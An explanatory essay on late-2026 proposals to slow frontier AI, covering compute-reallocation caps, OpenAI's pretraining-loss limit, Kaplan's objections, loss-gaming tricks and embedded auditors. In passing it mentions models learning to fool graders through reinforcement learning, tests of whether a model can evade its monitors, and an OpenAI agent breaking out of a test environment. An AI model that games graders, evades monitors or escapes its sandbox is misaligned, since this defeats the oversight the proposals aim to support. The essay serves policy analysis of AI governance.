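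*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, measure different chips in a common unit and record which jobs help make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The paper illustrates the idea with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
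|---|---|---|
| Research and training to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. In a companion post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by about a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They doubt that a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan S.

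A cap on the share of compute a company can use for research allows more research as the company grows. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute cuts its research from 66 units to 15 to meet a 15 per cent cap. If its total compute doubles every year, the cap will allow 60 units after two years, almost as much as the company used at the start. The cap would still make a large difference, because the company might otherwise be using 264 units by then. Growth in the number of cars weakened Beijing's driving ban in a similar way.

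Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could do research on computers outside the log or classify it as something else, and they warn that this can happen without deliberate deception. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with additional checks. If they mean 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent of its compute on research might be using 21 per cent.

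As one safeguard, the company would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly drawn projects that it had classified as not making AI more capable. Larger projects would be more likely to be drawn. If 10 per cent of the compute in that category were going to hidden research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of that research. If 2 per cent were, the chance would be 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the research from the company's own description.

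A limit on American companies alone might let Chinese companies catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can take this risk because, although its research lead is only a few months, it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. It could therefore slow its research and still run far more AI systems than China. This argument requires the compute advantage to last, which depends partly on export controls.

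### Which work counts

A cap on research needs a definition of work that makes AI more capable, or "capabilities activities". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements:

- Restricting compute for these activities must substantially slow AI progress.
- This must remain true even if companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition.
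- Reasonable experts must largely agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

Relabelling is a serious problem because much AI work has several purposes. A company that trains a model to find security flaws could call this a safety test, a product for customers or research on better AI, and each label might be partly true. If the definition depended on the company's stated purpose, the company could choose an exempt label. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety.

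Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for customers. They argue that outside access spreads both the power of AI and information about what it can do. But they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both.

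Suppose a company may use 15 units of compute to make AI more capable. If it mislabels another 10 units and the auditors miss them, it uses 25 units, two-thirds more than the limit, and competitors have a reason to copy it. If the auditors count 5 units of real safety research toward the limit, only 10 units remain for making AI more capable, and progress is slower than planned. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count too much rather than too little. But the company could then drop the safety research, and allowing time for that research is one purpose of the delay.

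To avoid judging the purpose of research, Lifland and colleagues would require a company to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from the compute it counts toward the safety research minimum. A company that used this compute to make AI more capable would be giving the results to its competitors.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on loss

OpenAI's proposal measures the model rather than the resources behind it. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is

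loss = −ln p

The overall loss is the average loss over all tokens. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50 per cent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from pretraining, and that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

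Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

OpenAI may soon reach the range that Pachocki mentions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The data cover only 13 models and a test set taken from OpenAI's own code. Toby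 Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may result from how OpenAI measured loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman supported perplexity as a measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

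### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes sharing such data but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number, and a cap could push them towards a more dangerous kind of training.

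OpenAI's own models illustrate the first objection. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
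| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have blocked little of OpenAI's progress in those years. Loss has fallen much faster in 2026, so a limit now could have a larger effect.

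In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would remain under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast at fixed perplexity as at the frontier of that group (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If leading companies progressed at that rate under a cap, a normal year of progress would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval).

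Ivanov is unsure whether the result would apply to those companies, because the developers in the data were also free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, companies would put more effort into other methods and probably make faster progress with them, so Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan's third objection is that this effort could shift to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows pretraining. Suppose a company uses 70 units of compute for pretraining and 30 for reinforcement learning. Once its pretrained model reaches the limit, the company can't use a better one, so it has a strong reason to move most of the 70 units to reinforcement learning.

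Kaplan thinks that using more reinforcement learning could make AI less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that a program or another model grades highly, so it may teach a model to fool the grader instead of doing the task. A driver who switches to a motorcycle to avoid a driving ban still takes up less road, but a company that switches to more reinforcement learning could increase the danger that the limit was meant to reduce. Kaplan is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

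### Shifting the number

Kaplan's second objection is that the training set-up and the test format can change a model's loss. How a company divides text into tokens also matters, because loss is an average per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other divides it into 150, their models have losses of 0.90 and 0.60 per token. Under a rule that development must stop once loss falls below 0.70 per token, only the second company would have to stop. Measuring loss per character removes the difference. If the passage has 500 characters, both models have a loss of 0.18 per character.

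OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the problem was not hard to adjust for. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same test set. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent body could easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

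Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a limit on loss gives them a reason to make a capable model do badly. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

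A company could inflate a model's reported loss less conspicuously. Suppose the rule forbids a loss below 0.70 and the model's true loss is 0.68. If the company makes the model give one token in every thousand a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, the average loss rises by about 0.001 × 40 = 0.04. The reported loss is then 0.72, and the model appears to comply.

Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to recover abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be ambiguous, because a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

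In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to worsen perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. A limit on capability scores would also reward companies for making models seem weaker. Limits on compute avoid this problem because a poor test result doesn't change how many operations the chips performed.

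### Progress kept in reserve

A limit on loss would not stop companies from discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, these methods could produce a sudden jump in model ability. Someone could also steal them and use them outside the agreement. Stein-Perlman considers this a basic flaw in limits on finished models and prefers to limit the compute that companies spend on research.

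Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI can lead to faster progress afterwards. Under a cap on research compute, for instance, a company could later move all its chips back to research. They would reduce this problem by limiting both the largest training runs and research on pretraining algorithms. The delay could still be worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the later speedup.

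### Several measures and an outside check

Kaplan would replace the single limit on loss with several measures. One is a capability score taken after all training, which would also include gains from reinforcement learning. The others are tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Faisal reports that Amodei has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested a wait of about nine months. To check compliance, an auditor would have to know when training ended and which models the company's researchers were using.

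Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures.

An early example of such access had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It gives METR's broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had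 several plausible interpretations.

An auditor could publish the percentage of compute used for research without revealing the research itself. Compliance with a research cap would therefore be easier to report than a general assessment of risk, although outsiders would still have to trust how the auditor classified the work.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but Anthropic invited METR in and kept the right to redact its report. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose their compute use in documents that carry penalties for false statements, first in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports.

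### The case for an imperfect limit

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite its weaknesses, if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They expect obvious cheating would probably come to light and companies could then improve the standard. A first limit could also make it easier to add others covering reinforcement learning and research. They recognise that it might instead crowd out better measures, but think the benefit of establishing a real standard is probably greater.

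Stein-Perlman thinks there are far better options and says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Davidmanheim would stop all training until companies had agreed on rules. Unlike a partial limit, a complete stop would leave companies no permitted form of training to switch to, but they would have far more to lose by accepting it.

So far, companies have slowed down only voluntarily. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a test environment, Constantin reports. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, according to Faisal. The companies did not need a common measure to do this, but their pauses did not prevent competitors from continuing.
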